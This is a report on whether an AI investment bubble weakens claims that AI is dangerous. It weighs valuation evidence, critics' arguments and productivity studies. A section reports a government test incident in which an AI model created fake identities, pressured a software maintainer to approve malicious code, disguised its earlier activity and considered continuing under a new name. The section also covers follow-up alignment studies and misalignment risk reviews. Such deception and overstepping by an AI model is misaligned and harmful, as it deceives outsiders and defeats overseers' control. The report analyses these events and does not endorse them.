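# Does an AI investment bubble undermine claims that AI is dangerous?

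## What a bubble is, and which claims about AI risk are in dispute

An investment bubble is a period in which asset prices are well above what the assets' future profits justify, and buyers keep paying because they expect to sell at a higher price. Economists, central bankers and journalists have argued for several years over whether artificial intelligence (AI) has produced one. Over the same years, researchers and executives, some of them at the companies whose shares are in question, have warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Many commentators reason that because AI is a bubble, the warnings are hype. This report calls that inference the bubble argument. Whether it works depends on what its users mean by "bubble" and which part of the warnings they want to refute.

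### Price and fundamental value

An asset's fundamental value is the present value of the profits its owners can expect to receive. Investors discount future money, so if they require a return of 10% a year, a dollar due next year has a present value of about 91 cents.

Suppose a company earned $1 per share this year, its profits will grow by 40% a year for five years and then stay level for good, and investors require a return of 10% a year. The share is worth about $44, of which $11 comes from the first five years of profits and $33 from later profits. If profits grow by 15% a year instead, the share is worth about $18. The company still doubles its profits in five years, but anyone who bought at $44 paid more than twice what the share was worth.

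The $44 price is a bubble if buyers suspect the share is worth $18 but pay $44 anyway because they expect to sell it for $50 next year. If they sincerely expected 40%, they just made a bad forecast. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) sets out the standard notation: *P* = *F* + *B*, where *P* is the price, *F* the fundamental value and *B* the bubble component. In the simplest version of the theory, *B* has to grow at investors' required return for as long as the bubble survives, so the $26 bubble component in this example must become nearly $29 within a year. The company's profits will never cover that amount, so it has to come from the next buyer.

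But nobody observes *F*. Raising the required return from 10% to 11% lowers the value of the fast-growing share from $44 to about $40, even if nobody's opinion of the company changes. Wang and Chen adopt the economist Eugene Fama's point that any test of whether a price is too high also tests the analyst's model of value. If an AI share looks expensive, the market may have overpriced it, or the analyst may have left something out.

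### Shares, buildings and talk

People use "bubble" for three different conditions: overpriced shares (the sense just defined), overbuilt infrastructure, and exaggerated talk. Each can occur without the others.

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor at the University of Chicago, complains in *We are Not in an AI Bubble* that many people use "AI bubble" to mean that US corporations are overspending on AI. He grants that this may be true, but argues that overbuilding isn't a bubble unless share prices are clearly too high. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he compared building data centers to drilling for oil, which is expensive and often fails but can still be a rational gamble.

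Some technology investors go further and defend overbuilding. *AI's double bubble trouble* (Thornhill, 2025) describes how they distinguish a "good" industrial bubble, which leaves useful infrastructure behind, from a "bad" speculative one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told Thornhill that bubbles are great because they push capital into frontier technology. Thornhill suspects that both kinds are under way. He also reports that about a third of AI capital spending goes into short-lived assets such as graphics chips, which stay useful for frontier work for about three years. This is a reason to doubt that AI will leave behind anything as lasting as the railways' track.

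Exaggerated talk about AI is also separate from a bubble in prices, since people can agree that there is a bubble and still disagree about the technology. Thornhill quotes Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), who expects AI to transform the economy and many people to lose a lot of money in a bubble. The scientist Stephen Wolfram agreed about the bubble but dismissed "artificial general intelligence", the industry's name for AI that matches people across most mental work, as a meaningless term.

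In the hype cycle, a model that the research firm Gartner popularized, expectations of a new technology surge, collapse and then recover to a realistic level. Whether most technologies follow that path is an empirical question.

### Lamont's four signs

Economists who want a diagnosis before the crash look for symptoms. Lamont uses four, and in January 2026 he found three of them.

| Sign | What Lamont asks | His evidence in January 2026 | Present? |
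|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluation | Are prices unreasonably high by historical norms and expert opinion? | Price-to-earnings ratios slightly below those of March 2000 | Plausibly |
| Bubble beliefs | Do unusually many investors think prices are too high but will rise further? | 67% of individual investors in one survey called the market overvalued | Yes |
| Share issuance | Are companies selling unusually large amounts of new stock? | Companies bought back more than they sold, by 0.9% of the market's value | No |
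| Inflows | Are unusually many newcomers buying? | Heavy buying by foreigners and by US individuals | Yes |

Lamont based his conclusion on the missing sign, heavy stock issuance. He regards companies as the "smart money" because executives know their own business better than outsiders do and like to sell stock when it is overpriced. In 2000, at the top of the dot-com boom, stock issued over the previous year came to more than 5% of the market's value. In March 2009, near the bottom of the financial crisis, companies were buying stock.

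In *Waiting for the IPO wave*, Lamont also said what would change his mind. An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The United States had only 90 IPOs in 2025, compared with an average of 200 a year since 1980 and 677 in 1996. Lamont would call it a wave if SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic each listed at $1 trillion, or if 300 companies each listed at $10 billion. One giant listing wouldn't be enough, since he thought Saudi Aramco's in 2019, the largest in the world at the time, revealed little about the wider market.

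SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which has invested heavily in AI, went public in June 2026. Just before it did, according to Fortune (2026), Lamont was already writing that "the season of chaos is at hand." By November he had gone most of the way. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'70% chance' we're already in an AI bubble*, reports that Lamont now gives a 70% probability to a bubble in the US stock market, and that he would no longer write the words of his January headline. US companies had issued a net $2.4 trillion of stock in the twelve months to November 12. A year earlier they had bought back a net $69 billion. (Lamont's January essay put net buybacks at around $500 billion a year. He seems to have changed what he counts, perhaps by adding the market value of new listings, which came to about $400 billion in 2025.)

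SpaceX accounts for $2.2 trillion of the $2.4 trillion in issuance, because Lamont's method counts a newly listed company at its full market value. The total equals 3.1% of the market, still below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021. Without SpaceX, issuance is $192 billion, or roughly a quarter of 1% of the market. Most of the remaining selling comes from the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), the group of companies that is paying for the AI buildout. They issued a net $276 billion, having bought back $144 billion in the year to November 2024, so the rest of the market, excluding SpaceX, was still buying back more than it sold.

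Lamont says companies may be selling stock because their shares are overpriced, because they need cash for data centers, or both. Selling stock to pay for chips is weaker evidence of overpricing than selling it merely because buyers are keen. Lamont's second reason for changing his mind is that real long-term interest rates rose by about one percentage point during the year, the same change that lowered the example share from $44 to $40. Even so, he calls the market possibly overvalued but "not absurdly overvalued."

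He had said that a successful Anthropic IPO would help make him certain. The IPO came the next day, November 19, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) notes that US share indexes hit seven-month lows at the same time, well into a fall in AI-related shares that had begun in early October. Reported values for the company after one day of trading range from over $1.3 trillion in Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026) to about $1.76 trillion in Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). On either figure, SpaceX and Anthropic together brought more than $3 trillion of shares to the market, the amount in both of Lamont's scenarios for a wave. But Anthropic's first-day rise of 17% was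 close to the historical average of about 19%, whereas in Lamont's picture of a full-blown bubble many new shares double on their first day.

Jay Ritter, the University of Florida professor whose IPO data Lamont uses, told Goldman Sachs that heavy issuance predicts low returns but, like most indicators, works only "about 52% of the time." If Ritter is right, issuance alone can't justify an estimate of 70%.

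### The size of the buildout, and who is buying

A buildout is heavy spending on physical infrastructure ahead of proven demand, and the AI buildout is very large. Tom's Hardware put the 2025 capital spending of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at about $410 billion. Global Rift puts the 2026 plans of four technology giants at more than $740 billion. A Goldman Sachs model cited by Wang and Chen projects AI-related capital spending of about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031.

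Much of the money is borrowed. The Bank of England expects AI-related bond sales by the largest cloud companies to more than double this year, to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is around 8% of all bonds from corporations with good credit ratings. Meta also plans to raise nearly $98 billion by selling stock.

The AI boom is nonetheless producing a lot of revenue. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, took in $81.6 billion in one quarter of 2026, $75.2 billion of it from data centers. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025. The bank Barclays expects AI to supply 75% of next year's earnings growth among the large US companies in the S&P 500 index (Rijo, 2026, *AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays*). Jon Gray, the president of the investment firm Blackstone, told investors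 that the negativity "has gone too far", though he conceded that some of the capital will be wasted (remark collected in late November by The Transcript, 2026, *High Alert*). Blackstone has money in the boom, so Gray has a financial interest in that opinion.

These figures show that customers want AI, but they are weaker evidence that the shares are worth their price. Nvidia's revenue is other companies' capital spending, so it would shrink if the buildout slowed. Some suppliers also invest in their own customers, who spend the money on the suppliers' products, and this circular financing makes it hard to see how much demand would exist without it. Anthropic grew but still had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Rift, whose title fairly describes demand as real and payback as in doubt.

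Wang and Chen come to a similar view by splitting the industry into layers. As of May 2026, they found solid support for the largest infrastructure companies, which have high margins and existing revenue, but bubble-like pricing in private developers of AI models, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-center projects. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with local bubbles inside it. That seems to fit the evidence better than a single yes or no for all of AI, and it makes it harder to judge the technology from "the bubble".

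Official bodies have warned about AI valuations without dismissing the technology. The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) says that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and points to rising debt and circular financing. It also says that AI could bring large productivity gains and warns of growing cyber threats. The Bank of England said the same month that the boom supports world growth but that its financing makes the financial system more vulnerable. The advisory firm Capital Economics was blunter in September, saying that a bubble was in its late stages and that its best guess was that it would begin to burst in 2027, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* (2026).

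*The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), written by ECB economists in a personal capacity, argues that share prices are likely to fall even if today's prices are entirely rational. While a technology is small, its failure would hurt only a few companies, and investors can spread that risk across other holdings. Once the whole economy has adopted it, a failure would hurt everything at once, so investors demand a higher return for holding the shares, which lowers the price, as in the example above. Adoption also raises profits, but historically the higher required return has tended to have the larger effect on prices. On this account, AI shares could crash because AI had succeeded, so a crash would not prove that there had been a bubble.

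### What the warnings claim

The warnings, too, contain several claims. Anthropic's prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to investors before it sells them shares, speaks of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Tangermann reports. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. To get from today's chatbots to such an outcome, a person has to accept four propositions, which together make up the risk claims:

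1. **Capability.** AI will become very capable. A common benchmark is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
2. **Timing.** It will do so soon, within years or a few decades.
3. **Control and misuse.** Very capable AI will be hard for its makers to control, or easy for others to misuse.
4. **Severity.** The result could be catastrophic, up to extinction.

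People accept some of these claims and reject others. One person may expect very capable AI within five years and trust its makers to control it, while another may be pessimistic about controlling it but think the problem is fifty years away. The claims about control and severity concern what would happen if very capable AI existed, so they can be true even if nobody ever builds it.

As an invented example, suppose someone estimates a 50% chance of very capable AI within fifteen years, a 20% chance that people then lose control of it or misuse it badly, and a 50% chance that the result is catastrophic. Multiplying these gives a 5% risk of catastrophe. If news of a bubble persuades them to halve the first estimate, the total falls to 2.5%, though some of the risk may only have been delayed beyond fifteen years.

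### The bubble argument, premise by premise

Its users seldom write the argument out in full. A fair reconstruction runs:

1. AI is a bubble: the prices of AI-related assets stand well above their fundamental value.
2. Investors pay those prices because they believe that AI will soon be very capable.
3. If the prices are badly wrong, that belief is wrong too.
4. Warnings of catastrophe rest on the same belief, or come from people who profit when others hold it.
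5. So the warnings are wrong, or much weaker than they seem.

Different users lean on different premises and hit different propositions.

| Version | Its central claim | Proposition under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak technology | Profits will disappoint because AI can't do what its makers promise | Capability, and through it the practical importance of the rest |
| Early technology | AI will matter, but much later than investors think | Timing |
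| Interested witnesses | People who sell AI spread the warnings because danger makes a product look powerful | None directly; it discredits testimony for all four |

The interested-witness version hardly depends on a bubble, since a seller can exaggerate about a fairly priced company. The other two versions depend on premise 3, which requires a link between a company's share price and the power of its technology. Competition can break that link by pushing down what AI companies charge. Customers then get most of the benefit, and the companies' value capture (the portion of a technology's benefits that they and their investors keep as profit) may be small however capable the systems are.

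Premises 1 and 2 are also in tension. In a true bubble, buyers pay because they expect to resell, and many already think the price is too high, as two thirds of individual investors did in the survey Lamont cites. The more the price depends on resale, the less it reflects buyers' beliefs about what AI will be able to do, and the less a crash could refute those beliefs.

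## The argument that an overvalued technology is not a grave danger

The bubble argument is strongest if investors have paid high prices because they sincerely expect AI to do much of the work that people do now, not because they hope to resell at a higher price. Strictly, that would be a bad forecast and not a bubble, but it would mean that investors and people who warn of catastrophe both expect AI to be very capable soon. Investors also expect AI's makers to keep the profits, while those who warn of catastrophe expect that nobody will be able to control the systems. If the shared forecast is failing, both conclusions are in doubt.

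This version rests on a premise that anyone can check: the technology falls short of what its makers promised.

### Three critics

The former Google and Facebook investor Roger McNamee (2026), in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, argues that an AI investment bubble undermines claims that AI is dangerous. He challenges AI's defenders to explain why there seem to be no business customers who pay more for AI than it costs to supply them. He writes that, according to surveys of companies, the promised productivity gains are slow to arrive, and that bigger training sets and data centers haven't delivered the promised benefits either. He also thinks large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, may be a dead end because they work by probability and will always make some errors. Farah (2026), in *AI doomerism is misplaced*, presents a related argument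 by the writer Cory Doctorow that AI's dominance isn't inevitable.

McNamee's complaint about customers concerns the sellers' costs. If a company pays $100 a month for a service that costs $130 to run, the seller loses money, but the service may still do $500 worth of work. You would expect heavy losses if AI were useless, but also if it were useful and expensive to run, or if competition held its price down.

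The errors are a better objection, but they affect profits and danger differently. A business that wants to replace an employee needs a system that is right nearly every time, while an attacker can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. An error-prone system can also deliver reliable results when a computer can check its output, as with many of the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026.

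McNamee writes that AI "may one day be transformative", so his dispute with the warnings is largely about timing. His list of present harms includes recent hacks of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and of Australian government agencies. He treats these as lawbreaking or negligence by AI companies. They may be, but they are also evidence that AI can break into other organisations' computers, which is the kind of capability the warnings are about.

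Mohamed El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes an academic version of this argument against two well-known warnings from 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He writes that both depend on the same chain of events: AI improves itself in a runaway loop, which produces a superintelligence (a mind far beyond the human level), which turns out to have lethal goals. He finds no sign of any of the three in the record of 2023–2025, and calls their thesis "a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble."

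| Level | Risk | Evidence, according to El Louadi | When | How tractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, observable | Loss of jobs | Documented; over 300 million jobs at risk | Now | High |
| 1, observable | Amplified bias | Measured | Now | Medium |
| 1, observable | Concentration of power | Four firms control 90% of computing power | Now | Low |
| 2, speculative | Superintelligence with harmful goals | Hypothetical; none observed | In 5–10 years or more | Near zero |
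| 2, speculative | Runaway self-improvement | None observed | Unknown | None at present |

The ranking is a useful record of what has already happened but a poor guide to what could happen, because any unprecedented event sits on the lower level until it occurs. It is also applied inconsistently, since "jobs at risk" is a forecast but appears among the observations.

El Louadi's technical evidence has problems too. One of his charts shows AI's error falling smoothly, without the sudden acceleration that self-improvement would cause. He calculated the expected error from the growth in computing power instead of plotting measured results, and the formula he used yields a smooth line whatever the systems are doing. Another chart shows annual research spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, shrank from 16.1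 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains on any exam have to shrink as scores approach 100%.

El Louadi's account of the bubble also counts against the bubble argument. He says that the high valuations reflect the expected value of access to people's behavioural data, not the probability of superintelligence. If he is right, a crash would show that investors had overpaid for data. It would not be evidence about superintelligence, because investors had never bet on it.

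In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus accepts that AI is already causing harm and that many of its risks are real. He also expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but he doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon.

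Marcus rejects the last step of the argument. Even if the machines are superintelligent, want to take over, and can't be unplugged, someone still has to explain how every human being dies, and he says he has never seen anybody do it well. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt but finds its explanation weak. He adds that people who imagine a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about how wars work.

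This is a serious objection to the most extreme risk claims, but it would be just as serious if AI shares were cheap. It also doesn't rule out less extreme claims. Extinction by 2030 combines the worst outcome with a very early date, and a reader could agree with Marcus about both and still expect a catastrophe that kills millions of people in 2040.

### What happened to programmers' output

Software is a good place to test McNamee's claim about slow productivity gains, because AI tools have spread further there than almost anywhere else. Two studies from 2026 measured programmers' output.

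In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a one-year target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting it.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers took up AI at different times, the researchers could compare each person's monthly output before and after they took it up, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

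Monthly pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. AI caused only part of that increase, and He and colleagues' main estimate is that it multiplied output by 1.46. Only about 12% came when a developer started using the tools, and the rest built up over months. Two stricter statistical methods put the average effect at roughly 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

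The developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of changes later reversed stayed flat. But the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. In code begun before 2022, the gain was small and not statistically significant. The researchers regard their result as an upper bound for the industry, since the company didn't limit spending on AI tools, and they stress that counting changes doesn't measure what the changes are worth.

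Their data also bear on McNamee's point about missing customers. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times. The company therefore spent about $19 per pull request, more than ten times the earlier figure. The monthly spending is still small next to a programmer's salary, and it shows that a customer was willing to pay far more than before. The company's records don't show whether $856 covers the supplier's costs.

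In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, through to finished products. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. By 2026 many developers who appear not to use AI probably use it privately, so they make a poor comparison group. The researchers instead matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

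The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone.

| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
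| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote seventeen times as much code but released 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, because people still review the code AI writes, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is only 0.25. If the output *Y* of one stage of the work depends equally on AI's contribution *A* and human effort *H*, the standard formula with that elasticity is 1/*Y*³ = ½(1/*A*³ + 1/*H*³). When everything starts at 1, doubling AI's contribution raises output by 21%, and making it infinite raises output by only 26%.

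The gains shrink again when software reaches its users. The researchers checked the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. Either the extra apps are poor or people are slow to find them, and the researchers can't tell which from the data. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could account for a lot of the benefit.

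McNamee has a point about productivity, and anyone who bought AI shares expecting seventeen times as much useful software has reason to worry. But the second study attributes the shortfall largely to the human stages of the work, and the tools kept getting stronger. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%, and the total effect reached 140% with the second generation of tools and 180% with the third. As recently as early 2025, a study that He and colleagues cite found that AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. This progress doesn't look like a dead end, though it doesn't prove that LLMs will go all the way to transformative AI.

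A bottleneck that limits profits from AI doesn't necessarily limit its danger. Programmers' output still depends on human effort because companies want someone to review the AI's work. An AI system that acts against its operators' wishes won't wait for approval, so people slow it down only if they notice and step in.

### What the systems have done

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, noticed that models had gone beyond the scope of a test and taken actions directed at real people and organisations. It was testing seven models on hacking challenges inside simulated networks. To measure the most they could do, it had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took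 the other two in a single run.

Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, but in the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. An agent in another part of the test posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

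The attack failed because a human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI also lists other reasons for caution. The models didn't break out of their secure environment. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but in others it misbehaved even though it had all the instructions it needed. Companies don't offer the models to the public in this configuration. The evidence is mixed on whether the agent recognized that its targets were real.

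*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) followed up that last point by recreating the test in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. AISI (2026) adds in its account of the follow-up that telling the model its target was a real, uninvolved person did not lower the rate of attack. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often said that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

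Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators wondered whether such incidents were stunts to show off the developers' products. That is hard to argue in this case, because a government body found the behaviour and criticised its own monitoring in the same report.

The incident is weak evidence about extinction, because a volunteer programmer's caution was enough to stop the most serious attempt. It is much better evidence about control, because a model deceived strangers in pursuit of an ordinary goal, without anyone asking it to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs. Attacks on outsiders at that rate are alarming, even though a product that did its job so rarely would be a commercial failure. Eight months earlier, El Louadi had written that AI models make false statements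 because of faulty pattern completion, not deliberate deception. He could fairly reply that Mythos 5 is not a superintelligence and that his lower level still stands. But a model has now displayed one of the behaviours that the warnings predicted in a real incident.

Human review stopped the attack, but this kind of work slows software releases in Demirer and colleagues' data. The company that He and colleagues studied sped up partly by doing less reviewing.

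### Low risk because of limited ability

The critics' best support comes from people who take the risk seriously. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers didn't intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

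The review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. Still, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its own argument with a similar claim, that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities".

If today's models are too limited to cause a catastrophe, the critics are right that the near-term risk is low, even if nobody knows how to control a stronger model. But that conclusion has to be checked again for every new model, and one part of it already looks doubtful. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found that they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold for AI that speeds up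 AI research. Crossing that threshold falls far short of a runaway loop, but it concerns the process that El Louadi listed as unobserved.

None of these findings depends on the price of AI shares. If the shares fell by half, companies might have less money to build the next models, but the existing ones would be just as good at writing code and deceiving maintainers. Anyone who wants to show that AI is too weak to be dangerous needs results from the systems themselves, such as a new generation of coding agents that achieves no more than the last one did, or models that keep failing at long tasks even when they don't have to wait for a human reviewer.

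## The argument that warnings of extinction are marketing

Many critics focus on the people giving the warnings rather than on the AI systems, and argue that talk of extinction is a way of selling AI. This is the interested-witness version of the bubble argument, and McNamee's title, which includes the phrase "all hype", puts it most bluntly. A boom makes this argument more plausible, because a company that depends on selling shares gains more from exaggeration than one that relies on its profits.

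The argument that extinction warnings are marketing is at least three years old, but it spread in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is out, and that this was not a marketing stunt. The post drew more than 115 million views, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. He replied that Coxon was right, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

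### How a warning could pay

Critics say warnings of extinction help AI companies by making their products look powerful, bringing in money, making the companies seem like the only ones fit to guard the technology, and distracting regulators from the harms AI is already causing.

The media scholar Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing could be more powerful than a technology that ends the species. In his view, an AI that can wipe out civilization can surely handle work email. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Marcus claims that venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, put in billions more whenever somebody shouts that AI will kill everyone.

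*We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 article by the science writer Philip Ball, gives the fullest account of how the companies that make AI also became its guardians. Ball calls extinction a story that the industry itself imposed. He argues that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that journalists and politicians were poorly equipped to challenge it. If AI is the product of special genius, its danger is further proof of that genius. The industry also presents technical progress as close to a law of nature, so stopping is rarely considered. Ball doesn't offer his own number to counter Hubinger's 10%, because he thinks the real counterargument is about the framing.

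The linguist Emily Bender has emphasized AI's present harms for years. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), she wrote that regulators need science that investigates real harms, "not glorified press releases about existential risks". In May 2026 she told the BBC that the companies' alarms were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In her view, the companies are telling people to look away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

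Lee Vinsel, a scholar at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic who believes a company's boast and turns it into a fear gives the company free advertising. Richard Seymour quotes the definition in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and applies it to the warnings from insiders. Refuting those warnings takes an argument about the technology rather than anyone's motives, and Seymour offers one too. He thinks that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat does, and that its "goals" are regularities that observers read into its output, so they can't cause the scheming that the warnings describe. But a regularity in behaviour can do harm without a purpose behind it. For example, Mythos 5 invented people to deceive a software maintainer, whether or not it had goals.

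*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory of why excitement about AI lasts. Ordinary hype ends when a product disappoints, but deep hype rests on a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so nobody can check it now and the money keeps coming. The paper identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that keep the promise from being tested, from what "artificial general intelligence" means to whether humanity would survive it. In this theory, extinction is a "wishful worry", an imagined threat that overshadows present problems and lets technology leaders pose as ethical guardians of the future. One of the paper's examples is Sam Altman, who sells AI as the head of OpenAI and is also behind Worldcoin, a digital identity project promoted as infrastructure for an economy changed by AI.

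The theory suits vague promises better than dated ones. Coxon's fear runs to 2030 and Hubinger's to about 2036, so neither concerns an undefined future, though an estimate of 10% would not be disproved if nothing happened. More seriously, Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", but the paper's evidence consists of statements and documents from people promoting AGI, which cannot show whether the technology is feasible. Belsunces Gonçalves assumes that the capability claim is false and then explains why people believe it anyway.

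Several of these critics don't think that the speakers are lying. In an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) wrote that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith. Seymour doesn't doubt their sincerity either, and Serazio says the talk is part of the sale, "intentional or not". This makes the argument a theory about which beliefs prosper, rather than an accusation of fraud: investors prefer to back people who expect AI to be enormously powerful, so such people end up running the companies, and some of them are frightened by what they expect.

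### What a speaker's interest can prove

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is gravely dangerous, and then hears an expert say that it is. How far their estimate should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the warning if the danger is real divided by its probability if it isn't. Say an expert with nothing to sell would give the warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 6, so the odds of danger go from 1:9 to 6:9, and the probability rises from 10% to 40%.

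An executive who profits from sounding alarming might give the same warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. That is a ratio of only 1.5, so the warning raises the probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 14%. If the executive would give the warning either way, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%.

So the critics are right that a speaker's financial interest matters. A listener who took the executive for a neutral expert, and then learned about the shares, should lower their estimate from 40% to 14%. But they have no reason to go below the 10% they started from, because discrediting a speaker only removes the effect of what the speaker said. To justify an estimate below 10%, a critic needs evidence about AI, or a reason to think that people warn less when the danger is real.

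A speaker's financial interest matters more the more the audience relies on the speaker's word. Hubinger did not explain in the post how he arrived at his 10%, and Ball complains that nobody seemed curious about it. Anyone who adopts the number is therefore trusting Hubinger's judgment, so his employer's finances are relevant.

A company's interest matters for the same reason when it controls what outsiders see. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) examines a frightening anecdote from the system card of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. System cards, which companies publish voluntarily, describe a model's training, failures and safety problems. OpenAI's version of the anecdote left out the prompts and human interventions that had helped produce the behaviour. The article calls such stories "the best advertising money can’t buy". The omission supports the critics'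 argument, because a reader who knew about the human help would be less impressed.

### Four predictions

If the warnings are mainly marketing, some things ought to be true that would be surprising if they were mainly sincere.

| | If the warnings are marketing | If the speakers mean them |
|---|---|---|
| When they began | With the products and the investment | Whenever people first thought about the problem |
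| Who gives them | People with something to sell | Outsiders too, and insiders at some cost to themselves |
| What companies ask for | No rules, or rules that mainly hurt rivals | Rules that bind the companies themselves |
| Effect on sales | Positive | Unclear, possibly negative |

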